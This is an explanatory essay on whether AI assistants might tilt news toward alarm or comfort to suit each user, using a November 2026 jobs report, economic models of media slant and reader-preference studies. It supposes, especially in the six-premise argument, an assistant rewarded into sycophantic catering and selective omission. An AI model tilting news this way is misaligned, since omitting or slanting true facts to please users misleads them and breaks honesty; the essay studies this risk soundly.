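# AI Assistants and the Appetite for Alarming or Comforting News

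## What it means to tilt the news for one reader

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these programs what happened in the news, what it means, and whether they should worry. An assistant writes a new answer for each person and may have a lot of information about that person, so two people who ask the same question on the same morning can get different impressions of the news, including how alarming it is. An assistant could learn to tilt the news, which means giving gloomy users a gloomy picture and hopeful users a hopeful one because each of them likes the result. It could do this without saying anything false.

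An assistant's language model learned from text that stops at some past date, so the assistant has to search for information about current events. It turns the question into one or more queries, gets back a list of pages, opens some of them and copies passages into its context, which is the text the model works from as it writes. The model then writes a summary, often with links. Each step leaves information out. A search on a big story returns dozens of pages, the assistant opens a handful, and the summary keeps a few facts out of hundreds.

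An assistant with memory stores facts about a user, such as a job, a town or a fear of flying, and places them in its context in later conversations. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), expresses the effect in notation. An ordinary system picks its next action *a*, which may be a search or a reply, with probability π(*a* | *s*, *h*). Here *s* is the outside situation, including the user's message and the search results, and *h* is the system's accumulated context. A personalised system uses π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*ᵤ), where *p*ᵤ stands for the preferences of user *u*. The same task can then turn out differently for different users, which is the purpose of the design.

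The preferences in *p*ᵤ may be explicit, when the user states them or signals them with a correction or a rating, or implicit, when the system infers them from patterns of behaviour or even the timing of replies. They cover tone, style of reasoning, topics, likes and dislikes, and stances on matters of fact. The system favours the actions predicted to get the best feedback from that user. The formula does not distinguish a user's satisfaction with a well-chosen answer from satisfaction with a welcome one. However, Xu and colleagues describe research designs, and a commercial assistant may do much less of this.

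Some assistants also prepare a personal briefing on a schedule, such as every morning. Because the user does not ask a question each day, the assistant chooses the topics as well as what to say about them. If the briefing leaves out a wave of layoffs, the reader cannot tell from it that the layoffs happened.

### How many people get news this way

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), drawing on a yearly international survey by Oxford University's Reuters Institute, reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call chatbots their main news source. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it is highest among people who already follow the news closely.

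In a late August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% said they never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). By comparison, 63% get news from television at least sometimes (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). The trade publication Press Gazette noted that Reuters Institute data show no rise in chatbot use for news in the United States or Britain. The two surveys need not conflict, because the Reuters Institute measures use in a given week and Pew measures use "at least sometimes", but the American trend is less certain than Pew's numbers alone suggest.

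Many more people see AI-written summaries without opening a chatbot. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% see AI summaries in their results at least sometimes, and 59% often or extremely often. But Eddy asked about searches of every kind, and the Reuters Institute points out that Google turns off its summaries for some news queries, especially breaking news, so the 77% doesn't measure the audience for AI news.

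In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. Much of this is interpretation, and an answer that interprets the news can lean toward alarm or comfort more easily than a bare headline can.

In the 27 countries where the institute asked, 9% of all respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source. If these self-reports are accurate, a little under half of chatbot news users regularly click through. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% beside the 44% of active users who trust AI news. Both numbers are correct, but the article doesn't say that the 4% is a share of all respondents, so a reader can easily take it for a share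 of users.

### The definition

A tilt is a difference in how alarming an assistant makes the news look to two users who ask the same question, caused by what the assistant knows or infers about them and not by the evidence. Let *L*(*u*) be the average level of alarm in the answers that user *u* would get to a given question. *L*(*u*) is an average because a model's answers to the same user can vary by chance. The tilt between users *u* and *v* is *L*(*u*) − *L*(*v*), with the question and the evidence held fixed.

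"Evidence" has to include everything the assistant could have found, not just the pages it opened. Otherwise, an assistant that fetched grim articles for one user and cheerful ones for another would count as faithful to the evidence in both cases. Evidence also includes the user's circumstances when they change how an event will affect that person. It doesn't include a taste for bad news, which doesn't change the event's effect on them.

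### One jobs report, written twice

On 4 December 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its employment report for November. Unemployment was 4.0%, and payrolls, the number of jobs at businesses and government agencies, had fallen by 6,000. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) gives most of the other main figures, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds several more. Suppose two users ask an assistant how the American job market is doing. The first has a record of gloomy questions and gets this:

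> US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The bureau also took 78,000 jobs off its September and October figures, which leaves September with a gain of just 3,000. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, and couriers and messengers lost 22,000. Unemployment was 4.0%, while the labour force shrank by about 178,000.

The second has a record of hopeful questions and gets this:

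> US unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and about 900,000 fewer people were unemployed. Payrolls were essentially unchanged, after a gain of 144,000 in October. Health care added 17,000 jobs, construction 8,000 and manufacturing 13,000, including 3,000 in semiconductors and electronic components. Average hourly pay rose to $38.10, up 3.0% over the year.

Every sentence in both versions is true, and every figure comes from the one release. The difference enters through six channels.

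*Choice of stories* tilts the news before either text is written. In a scheduled briefing, the hopeful user might get a story about a medical advance instead of the jobs report. *Order* determines which number the reader sees first and takes for the main point. *Emphasis* is how much space each fact gets. The first version spends two sentences on the earlier months, while the second spends only half a sentence. *Omission* removes the 4.5% figure from a year ago from one text and the 78,000 lost jobs from the other.

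*Wording* affects how large a fact feels. "Cut 6,000 jobs" suggests dismissals, but the figure is the net change after all hiring and departures. Private employers added 6,000 jobs while government shed 12,000. With nearly 164 million Americans employed, a loss of 6,000 is about one job in 27,000. Professional editors face the same choice of wording. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) report the same release.

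*Stated odds* matter when the user asks what will happen next. Suppose careful forecasters put the chance of a recession within a year anywhere from 15% to 30%. An assistant could accurately say the risk is "as high as 30%" or "as low as 15%."

An assistant can also tilt the news by choosing whom to quote. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire. Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who called the report "shocking". An assistant could quote only Weinberg to a user who wants comfort and only Long to a user who wants alarm, without adding an adjective of its own.

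Both versions leave out how large a monthly change in payrolls must be to be statistically significant, the fact that would do most to reconcile them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), in the edition for October, puts that threshold at about 122,000. A measured loss of 6,000 is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. That range includes both the previous year's average of 67,000 and the gain of roughly 90,000 that analysts had expected. The bureau itself called the November number "essentially unchanged."

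Even experts who know about the margin of error disagreed, so the bureau's wording can't serve as a neutral text against which to measure every answer. Rainey reports that unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason, because people had left the labour force. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that the labour force is probably not shrinking yet and that press coverage wrongly discounted the good news. He calls the payroll figure "soft but not terrible". Most news has no agreed midpoint, so this section defines tilt by comparing the answers two users receive. The comparison doesn't show which user got the worse account. One may have received a fair summary and the other a distorted one, or both may have been misled in opposite directions.

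### What does not count as tilt

Political slant moves an account toward one side's view, while tilt moves it toward alarm or calm, so two voters for the same party can receive opposite tilts. An assistant would be doing both if it made the economy look bad to the government's opponents because they would enjoy it. According to The Decoder's summary of the Reuters Institute findings, personalised answers may reinforce what users already believe. That risk is related to tilt but distinct from it, because a person can believe that things are bad and still not enjoy reading about it.

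Relevance is the easiest thing to mistake for tilt. If a farmer gets a frost warning and an office worker in the same county does not, the farmer's news looks worse, as it should, because frost will do the farmer more harm. Similarly, a courier has good reason to hear about the 22,000 jobs lost among couriers and messengers in the jobs report. News is tilted when it changes with a reader's taste for alarming or comforting news while their circumstances stay the same. A cheerful courier and a gloomy one should therefore both hear about those job losses.

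An assistant can be kind without tilting the news. Tone is the warmth and manner of an answer, while substance is the facts, odds and judgements it conveys. An assistant may tell an anxious user "this is a worrying thing to read about" and then give the same figures and odds anyone else would get. Wording can affect either tone or substance. A gentle opening affects only tone, but writing "essentially unchanged" in place of "cut" affects substance, because it conveys a judgement about the size of the change.

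Uniform softening makes the news calmer for everyone by the same amount. This is a bias, possibly a serious one, but *L*(*u*) − *L*(*v*) stays at zero. A user may also ask for a filter, such as no crime stories or nothing about war before breakfast. That user has asked for something different from what other people get and knows what is missing.

### Hard cases

If a user tells the assistant "only good news" for the morning briefing, the instruction is a filter. Suppose the same user asks a month later whether now is a bad time to leave a job, and the assistant, still following that instruction, gives the hopeful version of the November report. This answer is a tilt, because the user let the assistant choose the stories but never agreed to rosier odds or a missing revision in reply to a direct question. If the instruction had been "always give me the bright side, whatever I ask", the case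 would be closer to a filter, but only for as long as the user remembered giving it.

A nervous flyer asks what happened in yesterday's plane crash. The assistant, which knows about the fear, reports the crash and adds that fatal accidents are very rare. A calm user who asks the same question gets only the report. The extra sentence is true and probably moves the nervous reader closer to the real odds. It is still a tilt under the definition, because the crash looks less alarming to one user because of what the assistant knows about them. That result is acceptable, since "tilt" describes a difference without judging whether it is fair. If the flyer had asked "is it safe for me to fly on Friday?", accident rates would be part of the answer for anybody. And if investigators suspected a fault in the type of aircraft the flyer had booked, leaving that out would be a much more serious tilt than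 adding the reassuring sentence.

The third case is a worried person who expects the worst but hopes to hear otherwise. Such a person might write, "I'm sure a recession is coming. Tell me I'm wrong." Belief confirmation, the preference for reports that match what one already expects, favours the gloomy version, while the wish for comfort favours the hopeful one. An assistant could cater to either preference, and either answer would be a tilt if another user with the same question got a different picture. The label "pessimist" is therefore not enough to predict the direction of a tilt. That requires knowing both what the person expects and what they would be glad to read, and a record of gloomy questions shows at most what they expect.

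### The argument in six premises

No known study has given an assistant a user with an established taste for alarm or comfort and then measured how alarming its news became. The case for treating tilt as a risk is therefore an argument, and it needs all of these premises:

1. **People differ in this appetite.** Some people lastingly choose, or are more satisfied by, news that looks worse than the evidence warrants, and others prefer news that looks better. If everyone liked the same thing, catering would produce uniform softening or uniform gloom.
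2. **Assistants can tell who is who.** Stored facts, stated wishes or the phrasing of a question must reveal the taste. The worried person who hopes to be calmed shows how an inference could go wrong.
3. **Training or product choices reward serving it.** Developers adjust models toward answers that people rate highly, and companies want people to come back. Either pressure could favour the welcome picture, much as it can favour sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
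4. **An assistant can serve it without detectable falsehood.** The two versions of the jobs report show that a writer can do this by hand with an ordinary news story. They do not show that any assistant does it.
5. **Users and competition do not correct it.** Readers might notice, click through to the source, compare answers with a friend or move to a more accurate rival.
6. **It does harm.** A reader with a tilted picture must decide worse, feel worse or understand other people less well than the same reader with an even one.

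If the six premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. But they are not independent. A user who cannot detect a tilt has little reason to leave because of it, so evidence for the fourth premise is also some evidence for the fifth. The premises can also be true to different degrees. If a user has only a mild taste for alarming or comforting news, and the assistant infers it poorly and is only weakly rewarded for catering to it, the tilt would be too small to matter.

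## Why news outlets cater to readers: the economic models

Newspapers had commercial reasons to please their readers long before AI assistants existed, and economists have modeled when those reasons would change what a paper prints. Their models bear on two premises of the argument, that companies gain by serving a reader's taste and that competition does not stop them. The models differ in what they assume readers want, which may be to see their beliefs confirmed, to learn only the truth, to feel a certain way, or to get news they can act on. Each assumption produces a different slant, defined in these models as the difference between what the data show and what the outlet reports.

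### Readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) begins with two imaginary newspaper stories about the same rise in unemployment. One is gloomy and the other is cheerful, but neither contains anything false. The same is true of the two versions of the November 2026 jobs report.

Their model puts this into numbers. A newspaper receives data *d* about something readers care about, such as the state of the economy, with higher numbers meaning better news. It adds a slant *s* and prints the report *n* = *d* + *s*. The reader expects the value *b*, and a reader who buys the paper at price *P* gets this much utility:

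*ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *ū* is the value of reading the news at all, *χ* (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, which takes time and effort to see through, and *φ* (phi) measures how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. Both penalties are squared, so doubling the distance between a report and the reader's belief quadruples the penalty for contradiction. Readers decide whether to keep buying a paper based on their general sense of how much they like it, rather than judging each story separately.

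If *φ* is zero, slant only costs the paper goodwill, so it prints the data as they are. Competition then lowers the price and changes nothing else. If *φ* is above zero, a paper whose readers all hold the same belief earns most by making its report as agreeable to them as possible, since it can then charge more. Substituting *d* + *s* for *n* and setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives:

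*χs* + *φ*(*d* + *s* − *b*) = 0, so *s* = *φ*/(*χ* + *φ*) · (*b* − *d*)

The printed report is a weighted average of the data and the reader's belief. If *φ* = 1, *χ* = 3 and the data are neutral (*d* = 0), a gloomy reader who expects −4 gets a report of ¼ × (−4) = −1, and a hopeful reader who expects +4 gets +1. The hopeful reader prefers this slightly slanted report, whose penalties total 12 (3 for slant and 9 for departing from the reader's belief), to an unslanted one, whose penalty is 16. A report of +4 would match the reader's belief exactly, but its penalty for slant would be 48.

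The slant follows what readers expect, which isn't always what someone who likes bad news would want. Suppose the data are −8, worse than even the gloomy reader expected. The formula now gives a slant of +1, so the paper prints −7. It softens the news for a pessimist because the pessimist dislikes being wrong in either direction.

The effect of competition depends on whether readers agree with each other. If everyone expects +4, a second newspaper prints the same +1 as the first, and the two compete the price down to zero. Adding more newspapers doesn't correct the slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that a country's readers may share a bias on subjects such as foreign affairs and law enforcement, and that a competitive press may not correct it.

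Now suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly between −4 and +4. A single paper that wants to sell to all of them aims for the middle and prints 0, which happens to be accurate. If beliefs lie too far apart, it stops trying to sell to readers at the edges. Two rival papers instead aim at −6 and +6, one and a half times as far out as their most extreme readers, and so print −1.5 and +1.5. Moving this far apart lets both charge more, because similar papers would have to undercut each other's prices to win the reader in the middle. This result holds when the papers use slanting rules of the simple form above and readers value news enough to buy even a paper that suits them badly.

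Someone who reads both papers gets a much more accurate picture. In the model, papers slant the news by leaving facts out. If a release has five encouraging facts and five discouraging ones, the gloomy paper might drop three of the encouraging facts and the hopeful paper three of the discouraging ones, but a person who reads both gets all ten. If both papers lean the same way, however, the less slanted one already contains everything in the other, so reading the second adds nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does. But only a conscientious reader who checks several sources benefits, and the average reader of a divided press gets more slant than under a monopoly.

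### An edition that nobody else sees

Each newspaper in the model prints one edition for all its readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer come closest to personal news in a footnote about one owner with two papers. The owner would make the papers differ to suit different tastes but, unlike two rival owners, wouldn't make them more extreme than the most extreme readers. Giving every reader a private edition takes that idea to its limit. What follows is an inference from their model, not one of its results.

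The reader at −4 gets a report of −1 and the reader at +4 gets +1, instead of the compromise of 0 that a shared paper gave both. The gap between any two readers' reports is a tilt equal to *φ*/(*χ* + *φ*) times the gap between their beliefs, here ¼ × 8 = 2, regardless of the data.

Private editions also remove the overshoot. Each reader becomes a separate market with no disagreement in it, so the result for shared beliefs applies, and rival sellers would all offer that reader the same slant at a lower price. A moderate reader who expects 0 gets an accurate 0 instead of having to choose between −1.5 and +1.5. With neutral data and readers spread evenly from −4 to +4, the average squared slant is 0 for the single shared paper, about 0.33 for private editions and 2.25 for the two rival papers. By this measure, personal news is worse than a general newspaper but considerably better than a partisan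 press.

Tailoring news to each reader harms cross-checking most. A person who buys two opposed newspapers can use each to fill in facts the other leaves out. If she instead consults two assistants that both cater to her expectations, she gets two reports slanted in the same direction, and the second adds little. To find the missing facts, she would have to read an answer written for somebody with a different outlook.

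The penalty for slanting might also change. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that their results would be the same if *χ* stood for damage to the newspaper's reputation instead of the reader's annoyance. Slant in an assistant's private answer may do less damage to a reputation than slant on a front page, because few people other than the user see the answer and can criticize it. If *χ* fell from 3 to 1, the slant for the reader at +4 would double, from 1 to 2. The model gives no reason to expect a fall of that size, and the penalty might rise for a company whose answers leaked.

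### Readers who want only the truth

Slant can also arise when readers aren't looking for news that agrees with them. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) assume that readers care only about accuracy but can't directly observe how good a source is, so they judge it by its reports. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sensible reader concludes that the newspaper is probably careless. This gives the newspaper a reason to avoid surprising reports even when it believes them.

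Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the truth about some question is bad news. The reader also thinks a source is equally likely to be good, in which case it is always right, or poor, in which case it is right 60% of the time. A good source will report bad news with probability 0.8. A poor one will do so with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. After a bad-news report, the chance that the source is good is therefore

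0.8 / (0.8 + 0.56) ≈ 0.59

For a good-news report, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.44, so the reader's trust in the source falls from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.64 ≈ 0.31. The reader now trusts the source that reports bad news almost twice as much as the one that reports good news, even though the calculation doesn't assume that the reader enjoys bad news.

A source that knows this will slant its reports. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, the poor source's evidence must be a better guide than the reader's prior belief, so the example needs slightly different numbers. Suppose the reader puts 70% on bad news, the poor source's evidence is right 80% of the time, and nobody can check the truth later. In a hundred cases, that evidence will point to bad news 62 times, while a perfect source would report bad news 70 times. To look like a perfect source, the poor one must also report bad news 70 times,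 and the least damaging way is to turn 8 of its 38 good-news findings into bad-news reports. Its reports are then right about 78% of the time instead of 80%. The source gains no trust by doing this, because readers who understand its incentives allow for the bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when readers think high-quality sources are rare, a rule forcing the source to be honest could leave it better off and its readers no worse off.

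Their main prediction is that independent feedback reduces bias. When readers may later learn the truth, an agreeable report that turns out to be wrong can damage the source's reputation. The more likely readers are to learn the truth, the less the source distorts, and above a certain likelihood it stops distorting altogether. Rival outlets can supply the feedback, so competition reduces bias, contrary to Mullainathan and Shleifer's prediction. But the rivals need separate owners, because if one owner holds all the outlets and they share a reputation, each one confirms the first report whether or not it is true.

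Weather forecasting fits the prediction. People have strong expectations about the weather and find out the next day who was right, and when forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people also act on forecasts, so practical stakes could explain the accuracy just as well. Gentzkow and Shapiro turned to sport, where readers care strongly about results but most have little practical stake in them. They compared *New York Times* sports editors' picks from 1994 to 2000 with the betting line, reasoning that a paper that flattered its readers would favour the two New York football teams. The editors picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often. This is consistent with the feedback theory, but two teams are a small sample.

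Readers get much weaker feedback on the accuracy of a lot of news than on coverage of a football game. Someone who asks whether the job market is turning may wait a year for the answer, and by then is unlikely to look up what an assistant wrote. Writing separately for each reader would also weaken the pressure to report honestly, though this too is an inference. In the version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model with two groups of readers, a paper read equally by both has to report honestly, because any report that raises its standing with one group lowers it with the other. If each group has its own paper, both papers can slant their reports. An assistant that writes for one person at a time never has a mixed audience.

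### News that frightens, comforts or warns

In both models, outlets move their reports toward what the reader expects. Neither model can represent a reader who expects a recession but wants to hear that there won't be one, because neither includes readers' feelings about the future.

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much a policy maker should tell a less informed citizen when beliefs themselves affect well-being. A doctor with an anxious patient faces the same question, because the patient's dread and hope matter in addition to whatever eventually happens. Even a doctor who wants to spare the patient anxiety can't hide bad results if the patient knows that the doctor has seen them. The doctor gladly reveals the best possible result, so the patient infers from silence that the result is less than the best. She then has a reason to reveal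 the second-best result too, so that the patient doesn't fear something worse, and the reasoning repeats until she has told everything.

*Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) shows that this full disclosure is fragile. If the doctor might not have the results yet, her silence is ambiguous, so she can hide bad news by saying nothing. When the patient also has a decision to make, the doctor may disclose good news and hide moderately bad news, but disclose very bad news because the patient would otherwise make a serious mistake. Assistants are well placed to hide news this way, because a user can't tell whether an assistant left a story out or never found it.

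Often an expert can't prove what she knows and can only make a recommendation. Kőszegi gives the patient a total utility of *w* × (feelings now) + (1 − *w*) × (health later), and assumes that the doctor wants exactly what the patient wants. Suppose aggressive cancer treatment is right for patients with reasonable prospects and palliative care is right for the others. A recommendation of aggressive treatment is then good news about the patient's prospects. In a borderline case, where the two treatments are about equally good medically, the doctor chooses the one that gives hope. This shifts the borderline, so she ends up recommending aggressive treatment to some patients who would be better off without it.

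An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose prospects are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and aggressive treatment is right for everyone above 0.5. A wrong choice reduces health by twice the patient's distance from 0.5, and feelings count as much as health (*w* = 0.5). Solving Kőszegi's equation gives a cutoff of about 0.28, so the doctor recommends aggressive treatment to 72% of patients instead of 50%, and average health falls from 0.50 to about 0.45. Although the doctor leans this way to make patients feel better, average hope falls by the same amount, because patients know that doctors do this and discount the recommendation.

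That last step depends on the patient seeing through the doctor. Kőszegi also considers a naive patient who takes every recommendation at face value. This patient does feel better on average, but their health still suffers. Whether comforting news from an assistant defeats its own purpose, or comforts users while still harming them, depends largely on which patient they resemble. Kőszegi notes that the results would be similar if the adviser preferred to give good news for any reason other than kindness, and a company that wants satisfied users has such a reason.

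People who dread bad news can also avoid it. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* models patients who stay away from the doctor out of fear, and finds that they never do so over small problems. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) also treats avoidance as a way to manage painful emotions. Bad news is useful to people who can act on it. But people often ignore distressing information when they believe they can do little about the risk, according to a University of Zurich account of research by Tillmann Eymess and co-authors.

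*You get what you want* (McCluskey, Swinnen and Vandemoortele, 2015) starts from the usefulness of news to readers. Most people are risk averse, which means that losing a sum hurts them more than gaining the same sum helps. Suppose a household's well-being is the square root of its income, and its income is 100. Losing 36 lowers its well-being from 10 to 8, while gaining 36 raises it to only about 11.7. A story that helps the household avoid the loss is therefore worth 2 units of well-being, and one that helps it secure the gain is worth about 1.7. Newspapers that want to sell copies therefore print more warnings than stories about opportunities.

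Phillips, writing for McCluskey's university, gives the example of food scares, in which readers learn to avoid beef during an outbreak of mad cow disease or spinach contaminated with E. coli. The example also shows a drawback, since people kept refusing spinach after the danger had passed. *Rational Ignorance and Negative News in the Information Market* (McCluskey and Swinnen, 2007) had already argued that demand alone could make negative coverage dominate. Both papers are theoretical. They show that demand from sensible readers could make news coverage negative without those readers preferring bad news, but they can't show how much of the negative coverage in real newspapers this explains.

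### Where the models part ways

The table shows what each model predicts when the evidence is middling, for a reader who expects bad news and for one who expects good news.

| Model | What readers value | Reader expects bad news | Reader expects good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Accuracy and agreement | Gloomier than the evidence | Rosier than the evidence |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Accuracy alone | Gloomier than the evidence | Rosier than the evidence |
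| Kőszegi | Good outcomes and hopeful feelings | Rosier than the evidence | Rosier than the evidence |
| McCluskey and colleagues | Avoiding losses | More bad news than good | More bad news than good |

Readers who expect good news will prefer the same report whether they want their beliefs confirmed or want comfort, so observing them can't show which motive they have. The two motives favor different reports only for readers who expect bad news.

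The models also differ on whether news would be tilted at all. In the first two, reports differ because readers' expectations differ. In Kőszegi's, they would differ because feelings carry more weight for some readers than for others, so a very anxious reader, with a high *w*, would get softer news than a calm one. McCluskey and colleagues' model gives everybody much the same gloomy mix. Readers with more to lose would value warnings more, but this doesn't count as tilt because the warnings are more relevant to them.

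None of the four models contains a person who simply enjoys alarming news. Mullainathan and Shleifer's algebra could describe one if *b* were the report the reader would most like to see, rather than the one they expect. With data of −8, a reader whose favourite report was −12 would get −9, whereas the ordinary pessimist, who expected −4, got −7. The two readers might ask an assistant identical gloomy questions, and catering would push their answers to opposite sides of the truth.

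### Tests that separate the motives

People demonstrably prefer sources that agree with them, but it is hard to show why. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30% of American conservatives, but fewer than 15% of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. Liberals may have found Fox unpleasant, or they may have honestly judged it inaccurate. The same ambiguity affects a 1979 psychology experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results matched their own views. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite the experiment to support their assumption that readers like confirmation, but Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that readers who want only accuracy would behave the same way.

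Newspaper data have a similar problem. In the 2000 presidential election, almost 90% of newspaper endorsements in the poorest quarter of US states went to George W. Bush, who did best there, against fewer than 55% in the richest quarter. Papers evidently resemble their readers. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) cites a 2010 study by Gentzkow and Shapiro as part of the evidence that outlets are politically slanted and that people read the ones that lean their way. But it argues that this kind of evidence can't show why people choose those outlets, because researchers usually don't know how accurate each reader believed each outlet to be.

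Their own experiments changed those beliefs directly. In late 2021 they recruited about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. In one experiment, participants learned that the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency, had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half were then told, truthfully, that a *Boston Herald* article had mentioned only the lost jobs. The other half were told of a different *Herald* article that had mentioned both numbers. Everyone could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of *Herald* stories. A second experiment did the same with a Republican health care plan, for which one article had mentioned only the number that suited Democrats.

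This design suits the question of tilt because the one-sided article was slanted by leaving out a true fact. If people care only about accuracy, learning of an omission should put them off, whichever side it favours. If they care only about having their views confirmed, an omission that favours their own side should attract them. The table compares people who learned of the one-sided article with those who learned of the balanced one.

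| Voters | Side the omission favoured | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Republican | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Trump | Republican | −0.17 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Biden | Democratic | −0.72 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Trump | Democratic | −0.54 | −5.2 |

Between 16% and 19% of people signed up after learning of the balanced article, so a drop of 8.6 points is a loss of nearly half the sign-ups. Both groups clearly turned away from slant against their own side. Slant in their favour didn't attract either group, and it didn't clearly put either group off.

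The Trump voters' results alone don't settle much, because omitting the fact about poverty hardly lowered their opinion of the newsletter's accuracy. Readers who wanted only accuracy might also have kept signing up, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would suggest. The Biden voters' results are more telling, because they thought the newsletter much less accurate when it favoured Democrats, yet most of those who would have signed up still did. If their sign-ups had depended only on perceived accuracy, and in proportion to it, their response to the Republican slant implies that a 0.72 fall in perceived accuracy should have reduced sign-ups by about seven points. The measured fall was 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.2.

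Chopra and colleagues then estimated that people put 41% of the weight on accuracy and 59% on confirmation, a difference too small to rule out equal weights. Among Biden voters without a college degree, confirmation accounted for almost all of the demand. Trump voters put an estimated 58% on accuracy, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that they differ from Biden voters. *Do People Value More Informative News?* (2019), an earlier working paper from the same project, found that people wanted a newspaper less after coming to think it was less likely to suppress information. The 2024 study replaces that paper, so the earlier, stranger result deserves little weight.

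The 41% can't be used directly in Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula as the share of a report that follows the data, because it comes from a different equation, which compares equal-sized shifts in people's beliefs about accuracy and slant. The experiments also concerned party politics, where "my side" has a clear meaning, and measured sign-ups for a newsletter that many other people would receive. Participants weren't asked whether they expected the economy to do well or badly, or which answer they would have liked to read. The results are evidence that readers' taste for confirmation can compete with their taste for accuracy, but they don't show whether a pessimist about the economy would choose the gloomy report or the comforting one.

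## Who wants alarming news and who wants reassurance

The risk of tilt depends more on how much readers differ in their preferences, and on whether those preferences last long enough for an assistant to learn them, than on whether the average reader is drawn to bad news, as the journalists' saying "if it bleeds, it leads" implies. The largest studies measure only the average reader, so there is much better evidence about the average than about differences between readers.

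### The Upworthy headline trials

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, grew very fast by testing headlines on its visitors. Editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story. The site showed a few of them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. One headline about the end of Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, said that the Supreme Court had made millions of people very happy. Another said that people would one day be embarrassed that the ban had ever existed.

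Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these randomised trials for *Negativity drives online news consumption*. The trials included about 105,000 headline versions, 5.7 million clicks and more than 370 million views. Many didn't vary the headline, usually because Upworthy was testing pictures, so the main analysis uses 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". A journal accepted their analysis plan before they received this part of the data, which left them little room to pick a method that suited the result.

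The headlines in each trial all described the same story and were shown to readers at random, so a difference in clicks came from the headline and not from the event. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word brought in about three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. That matters to a site with hundreds of millions of views, but it can't be detected in a single reader's behaviour. The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy.

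Robertson and colleagues also counted words linked to particular emotions, expecting anger, fear and sadness all to attract clicks. Sadness words slightly increased clicks, fear words reduced them by a similar amount, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Fear is the emotion closest to alarm, so the best-known evidence that bad news attracts clicks doesn't show that frightening news does.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of trials, reported that 22% of them were probably not properly randomised. From June 2013 to January 2014, a cache, which stores ready-made copies of web pages, seems to have served everybody one version of a page for a while and then switched to the next. When Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful trials, the results were nearly identical.

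The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The trials ran from January 2013 to April 2015, when this style of headline was new, and click rates fell as the site got older. Upworthy also advertised itself as a source of positive news, so its visitors may have differed from other readers. Yet people who came for uplifting stories still clicked more on headlines with negative words. Rarity can't explain this, because negative words made up 2.6% of all the words in the headlines and positive words made up 2.8%.

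### What a click leaves out

People click on a headline before they read the story, so a click shows what caught their attention, not whether they were glad to have read it. They might click to check on a threat or because the headline left something out. The Upworthy Research Archive contains only total views and clicks for each version, not data on individual visitors, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt.

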